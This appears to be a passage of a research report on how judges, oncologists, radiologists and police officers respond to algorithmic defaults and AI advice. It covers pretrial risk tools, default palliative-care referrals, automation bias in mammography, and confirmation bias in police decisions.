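Although the Kentucky law had a large effect on bail decisions, it did little to reduce the number of people in jail. Stevenson and Doleac found that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose from 63% to 67%, while full compliance would have raised it by 37 points. Within a couple of years, the share had fallen below its pre-reform level. Virginia introduced a tool meant to divert low-risk offenders from prison and jail, but the diversion rate went from 34% to 33%. A review, *Man and Machine* (2026), describes the effect of such tools on pretrial and sentencing decisions generally as modest or nonexistent.

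A rise of 15 points and a rise of four can both be right because they measure different things. Albright counted initial decisions not to require money, while Stevenson and Doleac counted people who got out of jail. Many defendants with money bail get out anyway. Some pay, and others get out after a judge reviews their bail. In Kentucky, the pretrial officer tells the court if a defendant hasn't paid within 24 hours, and the judge can change the terms.

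The two studies' samples don't match exactly, so the following arithmetic is rough. Before the law, about 31 of every 100 low- and moderate-risk defendants received lenient bail and 63 were released, so at least 32 must have been released despite money bail. The law moved 15 more people from money bail to lenient bail, but only those who would otherwise have stayed in jail added to the release rate. A net gain of four would mean that about 11 of the 15 would have been released anyway. That is plausible if judges first dropped money bail for people they had been asking for small sums. Those 11 may still have benefited by keeping their money and perhaps going home sooner, but the release rate doesn't measure those benefits.

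The law's effect was also limited because judges often overrode its recommendation. Doing so took only two words, and a default that easy to override does not restrain a judge with firm views. Lenient bail rose from 31% to about 46% of the cases for which the law recommended it, so judges still demanded money in more than half of them. Stevenson and Doleac found that some Kentucky judges released over 70% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, while others released almost none. The median judge released 37%.

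The effect faded within a few years. The Intercept (2020) reported that release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points soon after the reform, but that more than half of the gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. Megan Stevenson, who wrote the first study of the law, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, told the outlet that judges were returning to "their prior ways". Experience may have turned some of them against the default, as it did the players in Roth and colleagues' game, because judges saw the failures of people they had released but not the successes. But Kentucky also switched to a different risk tool in July 2013, so judges' reactions to the original recommendation may not explain all of the decline.

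Under a separate programme, Kentucky automatically released without bail people arrested for low-level offences, so the default did not depend on a judge's agreement. In *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, Albright (2025) found that the programme cut the total hours these people spent in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests rose by 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

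## Cancer clinics in Tennessee: algorithmic referrals that go ahead unless the doctor objects

In Kentucky, a judge had to announce a decision on every call, so following the recommendation took almost as much effort as rejecting it. A default is likely to be stronger when following it takes no action. At seven cancer clinics in Tennessee, a nurse offered a palliative care appointment to each patient selected by an algorithm, unless the patient's doctor objected within 48 hours. *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell et al., 2025) reports that 43.9% of these patients completed a palliative care visit within 12 weeks, compared with 8.3% at eight similar clinics that left referral to the doctor.

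Palliative care relieves symptoms and supports people with serious illnesses. It can run alongside chemotherapy, unlike hospice care, which is mainly for people in their last months. US guidelines recommend it early in advanced cancer, but The ASCO Post's *How Embedding an Algorithm-Based Referral System Into Electronic Health Records* cites a study in which only 10% of Medicare patients with late-stage cancer received it early. Some oncologists think of it as care for the dying, worry about how patients will take the suggestion, or have trouble telling who needs it most.

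### From the score to the visit

The BE-a-PAL trial ran from November 2022 to December 2023 and covered 562 patients with stage III or IV lung cancer or cancers of the digestive system other than bowel cancer. Every Sunday, software went through the records of patients with appointments in the coming week and added up risk factors taken from national guidelines. Patients with stage IV cancer qualified for referral with one point, and those with stage III with two. The software used no machine learning. Ravi Parikh, who led the trial, called it "a simple rules-based algorithm" in Targeted Oncology's *Algorithm-Based Referrals Increase Palliative Care for Advanced Cancer Patients* (2024).

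Research staff then checked the charts and removed patients whose scores were wrong, who had died or entered hospice, or who already had a palliative care appointment.

At the seven default clinics, the doctor received an inbox message explaining why the patient qualified. The doctor had to reply to stop the referral, and the message asked for a reason, a requirement known as accountable justification. If 48 hours passed without an objection, a nurse phoned the patient, introduced palliative care from a script and offered a visit.

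| Default clinics | Patients | Share of all 296 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified for referral | 296 | 100% |
| Doctor did not opt out | 265 | 89.5% |
| Patient agreed to a visit | 166 | 56.1% |
| Patient completed a visit within 12 weeks | 130 | 43.9% |

Under usual care, only 22 of 266 patients (8%) completed a visit, partly because staff had already removed patients with appointments. The trial therefore measured the default's effect on people whom doctors had so far passed over. Parikh and colleagues had planned for a rise from 27% to 44%, and they reached 44% from a much lower starting point.

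At the default clinics, patients with higher scores were only slightly more likely to complete a visit: 44.9% of those with more than three points did, compared with 43.6% of those with three or fewer. This is weak evidence that doctors and patients ignored how badly each person needed the referral, because everyone in the trial had already met the threshold and the sickest patients may have found it hardest to attend. The score also had no external validation, so a high total may be a poor guide to need.

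The default also narrowed differences between groups of patients. Under usual care, 17.2% of patients with digestive cancers completed a visit, compared with 5.5% of those with lung cancer. At the default clinics, the figures were 46.2% and 43.3%. One would expect this if the default had replaced the doctors' referral habits with a single rule.

### Treatment near death and quality of life

Within 24 weeks, 179 of the 562 patients had died, a similar share in both groups. Of the 92 who died in the default group, six (6.5%) received chemotherapy, immunotherapy or targeted drugs in their last 14 days, compared with 14 of 87 (16.1%) under usual care. Guidelines count such late treatment as low-value care, so a reduction of that size would be a real benefit. But the comparison is based on only 20 treated patients, Parikh and colleagues had listed it as an exploratory outcome, and its P value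 was .05, the usual threshold for significance. The share of patients who entered hospice only in their last three days was 9.8% in the default group and 13.8% under usual care, a difference that could easily be chance.

The default referrals didn't improve quality of life compared with usual care. On a questionnaire scored from 0 to 56, the average rose by 1.2 points over 24 weeks in the default group and by 1.4 points under usual care. Only 78 people answered the final survey, about half of those who answered the first. Parikh told The ASCO Post he saw the result as "more of an issue with the measurement and response rate" than a true finding. He may be right, since earlier, more tightly controlled trials found a benefit. But patients in those trials had up to six visits, while the typical patient who saw the palliative team in Tennessee had about three.

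The survey compared people who had received palliative care at the default clinics with a random selection of control patients, so it was also not a clean randomised comparison. The evidence that these visits made patients feel better therefore comes from other trials, and BE-a-PAL mainly shows how to get more people to a first appointment.

### How much of the increase came from the default?

The default clinics differed from the others in several ways. Doctors learned which patients qualified and why. Referrals went ahead unless the doctor objected, and doctors who objected had to give a reason. A nurse raised the subject with the patient and booked the visit. Doctors in both groups already received reports comparing their referral rates with their colleagues', so those reports can't explain the gap. To isolate the effect of the default, the trial would have needed a third group of clinics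 with the same message and the same nurse, where the nurse called only if the doctor replied "yes".

Suppose doctors in that third group had said yes for half of their patients, and those patients had completed visits at the rate seen in the trial (130 out of 265, or 49%). About 25% of all qualifying patients would then have completed a visit. The default would account for 19 of the 36 extra percentage points, and the rest of the package for about 17. If doctors had said yes for 80% of patients, the default would account for fewer than five points. BE-a-PAL does not rule out either estimate.

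Parikh gives the nurse much of the credit. In AJMC's *Dr Ravi Parikh Presents Groundbreaking BE-a-PAL Data on Default Palliative Care Referrals* (2024), he says that the standard wording was "maybe just as important as the algorithm or the default itself". Oncologists otherwise describe palliative care in very different ways, and patients who hear that it is for the end of life may well refuse. The size of the effect also suggests that the default did not act alone, because it was larger than similar nudges had produced before. According to the trial's registry entry, Veeva's *Predictive Analytics and Behavioral Nudges to Improve Palliative Care in Advanced Cancer*, those nudges had raised other recommended practices by 10 to 25 points.

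The effects of the nurse and the default are hard to separate, because the default allowed the nurse to call without waiting for the doctor. Together they spared the oncologist the paperwork and a conversation that many oncologists find awkward. Fear of blame, the favoured explanation for the behaviour of Kentucky's judges, probably matters less here, since doctors seldom get into trouble for an unnecessary palliative visit.

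### The reasons doctors gave

Accountable justification can make objecting a little more trouble and can also collect information that the score lacks. Doctors opted out for 31 patients. The most common reason, given for 12 of them, was that the patient's symptoms or general condition were not bad enough. Doctors cited an obstacle specific to the patient in seven cases and thought it was too early in another seven.

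Personal obstacles are a good reason to override the default. Parikh's example is a patient known to be reluctant to talk about the end of life, which a score built from medical records probably wouldn't reflect. "Too early" is a more doubtful reason, because the guidelines recommend early referral and the default was meant to counter the belief that referral should wait. Asking doctors for their reasons revealed that belief, but their objections still stopped the referrals.

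Parikh told AJMC that in all his trials of defaults, a small group of clinicians opt out of everything because they want to keep the decision for themselves. Parikh and colleagues write that 10.5% of clinicians opted out, but the figure is a share of patients, so a few clinicians who always object could account for much of it. The 31 patients whose doctors opted out had records much like those of the other patients. Their doctors may have objected regardless of the patient, or they may have used good judgment about things the records leave out, and 31 patients are too few to tell which.

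No group of doctors could opt out without being asked for a reason, so the trial can't show whether the requirement discouraged anybody.

### Default reminders in Pennsylvania

Several of the same researchers had already run trials at the University of Pennsylvania's cancer clinics, with a more sophisticated algorithm and a much weaker default. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) describes an effort to get oncologists to hold more "serious illness conversations", structured talks about what patients understand of their illness and what they want from their care. A machine-learning model estimated each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. Every Thursday, clinicians received an email that showed how many of these conversations they had held compared with their colleagues and linked to a list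 of up to six high-risk patients with appointments the following week. They also received a text reminder on the morning of each appointment, unless they had ticked a box to decline it.

If a doctor did nothing, this system sent them a text message, but the doctor still had to start the conversation. The clinics adopted the system in random order, and the share of high-risk visits that led to a documented conversation rose from 3.6% before adoption to 15.2% after.

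Manz and colleagues suspected that the default was the most powerful component but could not separate its effect from the others. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that after 40 weeks, conversations had also become more common with patients whom the model had not flagged, rising from 0.9% to 3.0% of visits. Doctors received no reminder texts about these patients, so some of the increase must have had another source. Doctors may have got into the habit of thinking about prognosis, or they may have been responding to the emails, which counted conversations with all patients.

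A later trial of 4,450 high-risk patients makes the emails look less important. In *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024), all clinicians received the reminder texts, and some were randomly assigned to receive weekly comparisons with colleagues as well. Within six months, 11.2% of patients whose clinicians received only the texts had a documented conversation, compared with 11.5% when the comparisons were added. A short questionnaire to prepare patients for the conversation also made no difference alone. Using the comparisons and the questionnaire together raised the rate to 14.1%, a barely statistically significant increase. Because every group had the texts, the trial couldn't measure their effect.

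The Pennsylvania effect lasted better than the one in Kentucky. In the 40-week results, 13.5% of high-risk visits led to a conversation, compared with 3.4% before. But in Relias Media's *Tool Identifies Patients in Need of Serious Illness Conversations*, Parikh attributes the increase mainly to "a small number of physicians who really bought into the intervention", while others doubted that the flagged patients were at high risk.

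Part of the drop in late chemotherapy in Tennessee may have come from the inbox message rather than the palliative visits. In the 40-week results from Pennsylvania, among patients who died, the share receiving chemotherapy or immunotherapy in their last 14 days fell from 10.4% to 7.5%, although the system there made no referrals to palliative care. Being told that a patient may be near death could be enough to make an oncologist reconsider another round of treatment.

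### Default consultations in hospitals

*Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Courtright, Madden and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that came closer to testing the default by itself. The trial took place in 11 US hospitals, and its main analysis covered 24,065 patients aged 65 or over with advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure. On the second afternoon of a patient's stay, the records system created an order for a palliative consultation and alerted the doctor. The order went through after 24 hours unless the doctor cancelled it. Scott Halpern, one of the researchers, said on the GeriPal podcast that cancelling the order was no harder than placing one would normally be. The trial therefore changed which choice took effort while keeping the amount of effort about the same.

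Consultations rose from 16.6% to 43.9% of patients and took place about a day earlier. After the 24 hours, each hospital handled the orders as usual, without a scripted call from a nurse, so this is better evidence than BE-a-PAL that a default can change medical care on a large scale. But the alert also told doctors which patients met the criteria, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the default.

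| Trial | What happens if the doctor does nothing | Outcome | Usual care | With the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parikh and colleagues, Tennessee | A nurse offers the patient a visit | Completed visit | 8.3% | 43.9% |
| Courtright and colleagues, 11 hospitals | The palliative team receives an order | Consultation | 16.6% | 43.9% |
| Manz and colleagues, Pennsylvania | The doctor receives a reminder | Documented conversation | 3.6% | 15.2% |

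The outcomes in the table differ too much for a strict ranking, and talking with a patient about dying is harder for an oncologist than making a referral. Still, the two large increases came where care could go ahead without the referring doctor doing anything.

In the hospitals, doctors cancelled about 10% of the default orders, palliative teams saw about 45% of the patients, and the remaining 45% were never seen. Some went home or died first, and the teams had no time for others because the trial did not require hospitals to hire anyone. The average length of stay, the trial's main outcome, did not change. More patients went on to hospice care or left with do-not-resuscitate orders, and about as many died in hospital as before. The Tennessee clinics avoided a similar backlog by referring only patients above a threshold, and these referrals added about 100 palliative patients over the whole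 trial.

### A good use of a default

A default pushes everyone it covers in the same direction, so it does the most good when one option suits nearly all of them. Early palliative care for advanced cancer is a strong candidate for a default. Guidelines support it, doctors underuse it, and a mistaken referral usually leads only to an unneeded phone call or appointment. A doctor who disagrees can stop the referral with a short reply.

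Under the default, a doctor's inaction no longer blocked a referral, but the patient still had to agree to a visit. Of the 265 patients whose doctors let the referral through, 99 did not agree. That is 37%, more than three times the rate at which doctors opted out.

These referrals still have drawbacks. Specialists' time is scarce, and Parikh acknowledges that seeing the highest-scoring patients quickly may have disadvantaged others. A patient who dreads the subject may also find the call upsetting and may assume that their own doctor asked for it.

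### What 48 hours of silence can show

Parikh told Targeted Oncology that the low opt-out rate "signals that most clinicians agreed with what the algorithm says". The National Institute on Aging, which helped fund the hospital trial, took that trial's low cancellation rate as a sign that clinicians would find the process acceptable. But a doctor might also not reply because she is on leave, hasn't opened the message, has no opinion, or disagrees too mildly to write out a reason.

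Let *a* be the share of referrals that doctors would support if they thought about them, and *s* the share of the remaining referrals that they let through anyway. If doctors never block a referral they support, the share that goes ahead is

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *s*.

Doctors in Tennessee opted out of 10.5% of the referrals. If they always opt out when they disagree, they supported the other 89.5%. If they let 70% of unwelcome referrals through, they supported 65% of all referrals, and if they let 85% through, they supported only 30%. Assuming doctors never opt out of referrals they support, they disagreed with at least 10.5%, but the opt-out rate gives no useful maximum.

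Other evidence does suggest that many doctors approved. *BE-a-PAL*, a 2024 conference abstract on the trial by Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, reports interviews with 12 clinicians, who considered the criteria appropriate and valued the nurse's help. The interviews are more informative than the absence of objections, although 12 people are a small sample and those with strong objections may have been less willing to take part.

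A clinic can offer a patient an appointment without relying much on the doctor's silence, because the guidelines support the offer and the patient decides. That silence is weak evidence that the score is accurate. Parikh told AJMC that doctors' general acceptance of the referrals was a sign that the algorithm was usually right, but doctors who don't read their messages would let a bad algorithm's referrals go ahead just as readily.

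One alternative to default referrals is to require an answer from doctors. BiotechHunter's *A Pragmatic Trial of an Active Choice Nudge* describes a hospital trial, with a planned 16,000 patients, in which an alert asks the doctor to choose between providing basic palliative care personally, calling in a specialist and putting the matter off. This makes each answer a recorded decision, but it interrupts the doctor every time.

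Research staff reviewed the charts and removed faulty referrals before the Tennessee doctors saw them, so BE-a-PAL provides no estimate of how many errors the doctors would catch. Their response to faulty referrals would have been the clearest sign of whether they were checking. A clinic that copied the default but skipped the chart review would rely on its doctors to catch the errors within 48 hours.

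## Mammogram readers shown wrong suggestions, and radiologists who discount the AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) planted errors in an AI's suggestions to measure how often radiologists caught them. The radiologists made far more mistakes when the AI's suggestion was wrong. This result seems to conflict with a larger experiment in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, where Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists give an AI's predictions too little weight.

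### Twelve wrong suggestions

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated system that the radiologists believed was an AI. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting mammograms. Categories 1 and 2 mean normal or benign, 3 usually leads to an early follow-up, and 4 and 5 usually lead to a biopsy. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

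| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference when the AI's suggestion was wrong but almost none when it was right. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, an error that can send a healthy woman for a biopsy.

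The drop from 79.7% to 19.8% combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. The study can't separate the two because the radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions, a limitation that the researchers acknowledged, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. If an inexperienced reader working alone would have rated 50% of the mammograms correctly, right suggestions raised her accuracy by about 30 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about 30. If she would have rated 75% correctly, right suggestions raised it by only about five points and wrong ones lowered it by about 55. Both calculations assume that the mammograms with wrong suggestions were no harder than the rest.

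The suggestions were right for 28 of the 40 later mammograms and wrong for 12, so a reader who accepted them all would have scored 70%. By rough calculation, the inexperienced group scored 62%, the moderately experienced group 64% and the very experienced group 71%. Inexperienced readers accepted too many wrong suggestions and also rejected some right ones. A typical inexperienced reader corrected two or three of the 12 wrong suggestions but gave a wrong rating on nearly six of the 28 mammograms where the suggestion was right.

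### Information, anchor or default?

A suggested category could have influenced these radiologists because it was evidence about the right answer. A radiologist who noticed that the first ten suggestions were right, and had no earlier opinion of the system, could reasonably put the chance of the next one being right at 11 in 12. Suppose she is right 60% of the time by herself and her mistakes are unrelated to the system's. The chance that the system is right and she is wrong is 0.92 × 0.40, or about 0.37. The chance of the reverse is 0.08 × 0.60, or about 0.05. When they disagree, she should therefore usually defer to the system, unless she has little doubt about the particular image.

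The first ten suggestions were a misleading guide to the system's accuracy, though, because it then fell to 70%. The same calculation now gives 0.28 against 0.18, which still favours the system. For a reader who is right 80% of the time, it gives 0.14 against 0.24, so she should usually trust herself. Some of the deference in the experiment was therefore reasonable, especially among the least skilled readers.

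The category could also have worked as an anchor, pulling a rating of 2 towards a suggested 4, or as a default. The design can't distinguish between these possibilities because everyone saw a suggestion in the same form. Preselecting the category for only some readers would have tested for a default effect, and showing others a category they knew was random would have tested for anchoring.

The effect may have little to do with AI itself. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert.

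### Studies with an unaided comparison

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, provide the comparison that Dratsch's experiment lacked. Ten readers from England's breast screening programme read 60 cases without AI, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial system that marked suspicious areas. The cases included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader detected 71% of these (about ten) without AI but 39% (between five and six) with it, and the extra misses were omission errors.

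The eye-tracking data fit this account, though the difference was small. On the missed cancers, readers fixed their gaze on a point 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it.

But the readers didn't simply copy the AI. On 14 healthy cases that it had wrongly flagged, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) shows one such case, where the AI's marks had suspicion scores between 10 and 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without AI, and two did with it. Perhaps the low scores reassured them. Readers may also have become less willing to recall women by the second round for some unrelated reason, which would produce both more missed cancers and fewer false alarms. This small study can't rule that out because everyone did the unaided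 round first.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) also compared readings with and without AI, testing nine readers on scans of the brain's blood vessels that included false alarms from an AI. On the scans with false alarms, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI but only seven of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating 19 times in both conditions. The groups were too small for the exact effect sizes to mean much, but the pattern supports Dratsch's finding that experience offers some protection.

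AI can improve readers' overall performance and increase the number of cancers they find, even if it causes them to overlook the cancers it misses. Gommers and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, had 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, with and without an AI system. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), the radiologists distinguished cancers from healthy breasts better with the AI and spent more time looking at the areas that contained cancer. In MASAI, a Swedish screening trial of 105,934 women that Sánchez reviews, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists.

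### Radiologists who underweight the AI

Agarwal and colleagues studied 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, and in some conditions they also saw an AI's estimate of the probability of each abnormality, the patient's clinical history, or both. They gave their own estimate of each probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers compared these answers with the averaged judgment of five experienced chest specialists, because most of the abnormalities have no definitive test.

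The AI's predictions matched the specialists' more closely than 78% of the radiologists' estimates did. Seeing those predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but didn't make them more accurate on average. Clinical history, which the AI never received, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, so an ideal combination of their estimates and the AI's would have been more accurate than either alone.

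To find out what went wrong, the researchers used cases that the same radiologist had read both with and without AI. Their model works with odds: a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. It describes the radiologist's final estimate as

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds from her own reading).

The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio from the discussion of confirmation bias. Someone who combines the evidence correctly has *b* = 1 and *d* = 1. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that radiologists have *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, so they give the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserves and their own reading nearly full weight.

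Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 20%, and the AI provides independent evidence of 6 to 1 in favour. She should move to 60% (odds of 6 to 4), but with the estimated weights she moves only to 32%.

The researchers call this pattern "automation neglect". This report treats it as discounting of advice, not as evidence of confirmation bias. The model gives AI evidence the same weight whether it supports or contradicts the radiologist's first view, so it can't show whether she favours advice that agrees with her.

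### Counting the same evidence twice

Discounting alone can't explain why the AI failed to help, because a radiologist who adjusts her assessment in the right direction, but not far enough, still improves it. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists also mistakenly treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both come largely from the same X-ray.

An invented case shows how this can mislead them. An abnormality affects 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 40%, while the AI puts it at 30%. Taken alone, the AI's estimate looks like evidence for the abnormality, because it is above the usual 10% and would multiply the odds by about 3.9. But the radiologist has already counted the shadow. If the AI's lower figure comes from analysing the same shadow, she may need to lower her estimate. With the estimated weights, she raises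 it to about 50%.

In the experiment, radiologists who ignored the overlap would move in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. The AI increased the average error in those readings, as the model predicts. It clearly reduced the average error in another 25.1%, where such radiologists would move in the right direction without going too far. It did slight harm in the rest, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out across all readings. The AI helped most when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, and did harm when its prediction was uncertain.

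Telling radiologists to trust the AI more may therefore not help. If they still counted shared evidence twice, a larger *b* would push them further in the wrong direction in more than a fifth of readings.

The estimates have weak points. The specialists' average is an opinion, and the researchers chose between models using tests they had not preregistered. Radiologists also differed widely, and 48% improved when they had the AI. Still, in all three versions of the model, radiologists gave the AI less weight than their own reading, with *b* between 0.25 and 0.53.

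### Dividing cases between people and machines

If radiologists are bad at combining the AI's prediction with their own judgment, a hospital might do better to keep the two apart. Agarwal and colleagues calculated which cases should go to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist with the AI. The best choice depends on the AI's prediction, the cost of a radiologist's time (about $10 a patient) and the cost of missing an abnormality.

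For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. Even where the AI's predictions improved radiologists' accuracy, the AI alone was more accurate than radiologists using it, and seeing the predictions made them about 4% slower.

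McLaughlin and Spiess also proposed withholding advice in uncertain cases, but their reason was that judges might be afraid to overrule it, whereas the reason here is that radiologists misinterpret it. Better training could change the answer, because many more cases should go to a radiologist with the AI if radiologists combined the evidence correctly. The calculation considers one abnormality at a time and assumes that radiologists would behave the same way under the new arrangement. They might behave differently if they knew they were seeing only cases that the AI could not classify confidently.

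### How both findings can be true

A person can discount advice heavily and still follow it into error. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 40%, and the AI's evidence, treated as independent of hers, favours one by 20 to 1. If she gave that evidence full weight, her estimate would rise to 93%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, it rises only to 60%, but she now thinks an abnormality is more likely than not, and if the AI is wrong, so is she. Dratsch's experiment measured how often readers made such errors when the advice was wrong, whereas Agarwal's measured how far radiologists moved across all of a real system's predictions, good and bad.

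The studies also presented the advice differently. Dratsch's readers saw a category in the same form as the answer they had to give, so they could adopt it unchanged, while Agarwal's readers saw a probability and had to decide how to use it. Dratsch told RSNA that showing the probability of each output might reduce automation bias. That may be true, but Agarwal's radiologists had probabilities and still combined them badly with their own readings.

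Prior trust may also explain the difference. Dratsch's readers began with ten correct suggestions. Agarwal's began with 50 example X-rays showing the AI's actual output, along with figures on its accuracy, so they had reason to expect mistakes. Other readers seem sceptical of AI too. In the January 2026 study *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader reviewed a first opinion from either an AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that opinion came from the AI. The second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged.

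The tasks also differed, as participants chose an exact category for a mammogram in one experiment and estimated the probability of an abnormality on a chest X-ray in the other. Neither experiment randomly varied presentation, prior trust or task, so these explanations for the different results are still conjectures. An experiment could test the effects of presentation and prior trust by showing the same predictions as categories or probabilities, after either a perfect or a realistic set of examples.

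### When only confidence changes

AI advice can change a radiologist's confidence without changing the rating. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) had ten trainee radiologists assess 223 breasts, then reassess them four weeks later with the AI output and their own earlier answers in front of them. The trainees changed the BI-RADS category in 9.7% of 2,230 readings. In another 14.6%, they changed only their confidence, which a study that counted only changed ratings would have missed.

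Confidence went up in 372 readings and down in 57. The share of readings with high confidence rose from 70% to 81%, while exact agreement with two expert radiologists rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%. The trainees seem to have gained confidence without improving much overall, although with AI they identified 82% of the cases that the experts considered suspicious enough for category 4 or 5, up from 72%. No group reassessed the images without AI, so a second look may explain part of both changes.

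Trainees who were asked why only their confidence had changed chose "trust in AI over initial judgment" in 83% of cases. That reason fits poorly, since they had kept their initial judgment. The other choices were that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, or "other/unclear". There was no option for the AI having agreed with them, so the 83% probably includes many people who felt confirmed.

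The same data are a reason for caution about how often readers "follow" wrong advice, because the trainees were exactly one category away from the experts in about 42% of readings before they saw the AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers secretly shifted 30% of an AI's suggestions by one category. Six breast radiologists went along with about a third of the shifted suggestions, whether they saw them before or after making their own judgment. Some would probably have given the same wrong category without the AI. The rate halved when heatmaps showed which parts of the image had influenced the AI, but the heatmap round came last, so practice may have helped. Pesapane, who led the experiment, warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026) that such maps show where the AI found something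 but not why, and can make a wrong answer more convincing.

People can also distrust advice and follow it anyway. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainees written descriptions of invented breast cases, each with a right or wrong estimate of the risk of cancer. Early-stage trainees chose the correct next step in 77% of cases with right estimates and 45% with wrong ones. Yet their median confidence in the estimates, on a scale of 1 to 5, fell from 4 for right ones to 3 for wrong ones. Advanced trainees' confidence fell from 5 to 1, and their decisions hardly changed. The early-stage trainees partly sensed the errors, but perhaps didn't know enough to act on their doubts. Like Dratsch's experiment, this one did not measure decisions made without AI.

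### Do long experiments exaggerate over-reliance?

Most of these studies ask people to judge dozens of cases in a row, which may tire them into accepting the AI's suggestions. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, tested this with 47 members of the public, who read 50 short biographies and guessed each person's occupation with an AI's help. The AI was wrong about one biography in every block of five. Among people who did all 50 in one sitting, the share following the wrong answer rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or 13 points from the first block to the last. They also spent less time on each biography.

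Either fatigue or growing trust in the AI would explain this. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues had other participants do the blocks in ten short sessions, at least an hour apart. This didn't clearly reduce over-reliance, but participants found the many sessions annoying, so the change may not have made the task less tiring. The group was also too small to support a firm conclusion.

Trust in an AI can fall with exposure. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 94 radiographers and students each read just three sets of X-rays with help from an AI, and their trust in it fell between the start and the end. The AI was right on 12 of the 21 sets in the pool.

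In Dratsch's experiment, readers had time to tire and to build up trust in the AI before they saw its first wrong suggestion. Placing errors at random from the start for some readers would have shown how much this mattered. Long runs are realistic for breast screening, where radiologists read large batches, but the number of errors is less realistic. The AI was wrong in 12 of 40 suggestions in Dratsch's main set and in 28 of 60 cases in Taib's. Readers who see that many errors have more chances to be misled, but also more chances to notice that the system is unreliable. In a clinic where the AI is seldom wrong, radiologists might check it less carefully and could be more likely to miss a given error.

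## Dutch police officers and civil servants: following advice that matches prior belief

Most of the radiology experiments compared right and wrong suggestions, but a test for confirmation bias also has to vary whether the advice matches what the person already thinks. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just like I thought*, did this with Dutch police officers, who placed somewhat more trust in advice that fitted their professional judgment. The prior belief in that study was ordinary police knowledge about how criminals escape. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands that also covered cases where the prior belief is an ethnic stereotype.

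### Choosing where to intercept a suspect

Selten and colleagues sent an online survey through four local police departments to about 400 officers with street experience. The 124 officers in the final sample completed 294 scenarios in total. In each scenario, suspects had fled a crime and the officer had to choose between two places to help close off the area. A mock AI system, modeled on a system the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two places.

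In one scenario, two people had robbed a cash machine and driven off in a fast car. Of locations A and B, only A was near a motorway entrance. Officers had told the researchers in earlier interviews that such robbers almost always escape by motorway, so recommending A counted as congruent advice and recommending B as incongruent. The other two scenarios involved burglars on a scooter with German number plates and a driver fleeing a stabbing.

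The researchers randomly varied whether the AI recommended place A or B and whether it gave a one-sentence reason. The reason for A was that robbery suspects often flee by motorway, and the reason for B was that the suspects could not then escape into the neighbouring town. Officers rated their trust in the advice from 1 to 7 on several questions, such as whether the AI had used the correct information.

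| Average trust in the advice | No reason given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Incongruent advice | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Congruent advice | 5.26 | 5.25 |

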